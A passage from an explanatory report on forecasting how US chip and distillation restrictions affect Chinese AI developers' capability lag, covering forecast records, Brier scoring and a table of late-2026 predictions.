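If a developer's training compute usually stays within a factor of two of its trend, one standard deviation is 0.3 on a log₁₀ scale. Halving compute is then a change of one standard deviation, and the old coefficients should be good enough to forecast the next model. Four such years in a row would reach the warning level. A tenfold cut is 3.3 standard deviations, so the 51% forecast is useful mainly as a baseline, and the forecaster has to model adaptation explicitly.

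The statistic can give a false alarm, because even a large intervention does little damage to the forecast if the coefficients would be nearly the same under both regimes, as in most of Rudebusch's simulations. It can also miss a problem, because it measures only kinds of change that have happened before. Developers have little experience of losing access to every stronger model at once, so there is no past variation to compare that loss with.

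Developers' own decisions are also useful evidence. The News International reports that Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre. If Moonshot had expected the new rule to lapse within weeks, it would have had reason to wait. One cancelled contract is weak evidence, but a series of them would suggest that developers expect the rule to last.

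### Recording a forecast so that others can score it

A useful record separates the forecast of compute from the forecast of what compute will buy. For the worked example, it could contain these entries:

- The restriction, its starting date and the developers it covers.
- The largest training run by a restricted developer before 1 December 2027, in FLOP, with a range.
- The teachers available to those developers, and the utilisation they are likely to reach.
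- The score of their best model on a named test, with fixed prompts and a fixed inference budget.
- The same quantities for a comparison group, ideally unrestricted developers that also trail the leaders.
- A result that would show that the coefficients had moved.

When the forecast date arrives, the forecaster should first put the actual compute into the old equation. If the cut turned out to be sixfold instead of tenfold, with the same adaptation, the forecast score becomes 67%. A model that scores 67% would then be evidence against the compute forecast but not against the equation's coefficients.

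One model isn't enough to answer the second question. Given the variation that Mertens and colleagues found between models with the same compute, period and developer, an 80% range around the 63% forecast runs from 47% to 76%, which includes the 51% forecast without adaptation. A simple comparison would need about 18 models in each group to distinguish a score of 63% from one of 51%.

The last entry in the record should therefore be about a group of models. For example, with 20 models in each of the four groups, the forecaster could commit in advance to concluding that the coefficients have moved if restricted developers' scores shift by more than 0.62 log-odds relative to the comparison group, after allowing for compute, utilisation and teachers. That shift corresponds to the sixfold change that such a test can usually detect, and a smaller one would not settle whether the coefficients had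 moved.

For statements that are either true or false, forecasters can give a probability and use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster has to average less than that over many statements. A statement that depends on a policy should not be scored if the policy never takes effect.

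### Predictions of a wider gap in late 2026

Several predictions from November and December 2026 show what such a record needs.

| Prediction | Condition | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's lag behind the best American models grows from 3–6 months to 9 | Complete loss of distillation | A date and a measure of the lag |
| Z.AI releases GLM-5.5 in the first quarter of 2027 or later | The new chip rule stays in force | A latest date and a level of capability |
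| The American lead in compute doubles from 6-fold to 12-fold in 2027 | Strict enforcement and no H200 exports | A forecast of capability |
| The American lead in compute peaks at 7-fold in 2027 and falls to 3- or 5-fold by 2030 | Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies | A forecast of capability |

The first prediction comes from an internal estimate by DeepSeek's researchers, which The News International reported. The headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives a lag of up to nine months, but it lists export controls and Chinese chips alongside the distillation crackdown, so a forecaster who scored the headline would be testing a different prediction.

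The estimate also provides a check on the worked example. At a G of 15.8, an extra three to six months corresponds to a twofold to fourfold loss of effective compute. The assumed threefold saving from distillation is in the middle of that range, although a different growth rate would shift the range.

The prediction about GLM-5.5 in The Business Times covers only a release date, and Rhodium Group's two scenarios cover only compute. If the coefficients stayed fixed and training compute changed in proportion to total compute, doubling the compute lead would add about three months to the capability gap at the same G. If the lead doubled and the gap did not widen, the forecaster would have to find out whether Chinese developers had adapted or had moved chips from inference to training.

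Even estimates of the current lag depend on the method. DeepSeek's own paper on its V4 model estimates the lag at three to six months, while other estimates are near seven, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. A reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, measures the lag using Epoch AI's capability index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October with a score of 162, six months after an American model first exceeded that score on 23 April.

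A lag measured by the calendar keeps growing between releases. If no Chinese model beat that score before 23 January 2027, the lag would reach nine months, and DeepSeek's prediction would seem to have come true even if no company had slowed down. Measuring the lag only on the day of each major release avoids this. A line fitted through many releases is smoother, but scaling01 warns in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it depends on the choice of regression and hides breaks in the trend, which a test of a restriction needs to find. It is better to report both measures, as that article does.

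The forecaster also needs a baseline, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models was already changing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models' shortfall had averaged 10–15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. If the shortfall would otherwise have kept shrinking, a restriction could significantly slow Chinese developers and still leave it at 6%. But American companies' use of AI in their own research could widen the gap without any restriction, and the Council on Foreign Relations thinks this may already be happening. The comparison group should therefore include developers other than the American leaders.

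tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, make a related point about a possible American slowdown. Today's lag doesn't show what the lag would be under a different policy, because part of Chinese capability comes from American models and smuggled chips. They suggest separating that part from what China could do with its own compute, talent and data. A forecaster could make one prediction for each part, since a chip rule and a block on distillation would affect them differently.
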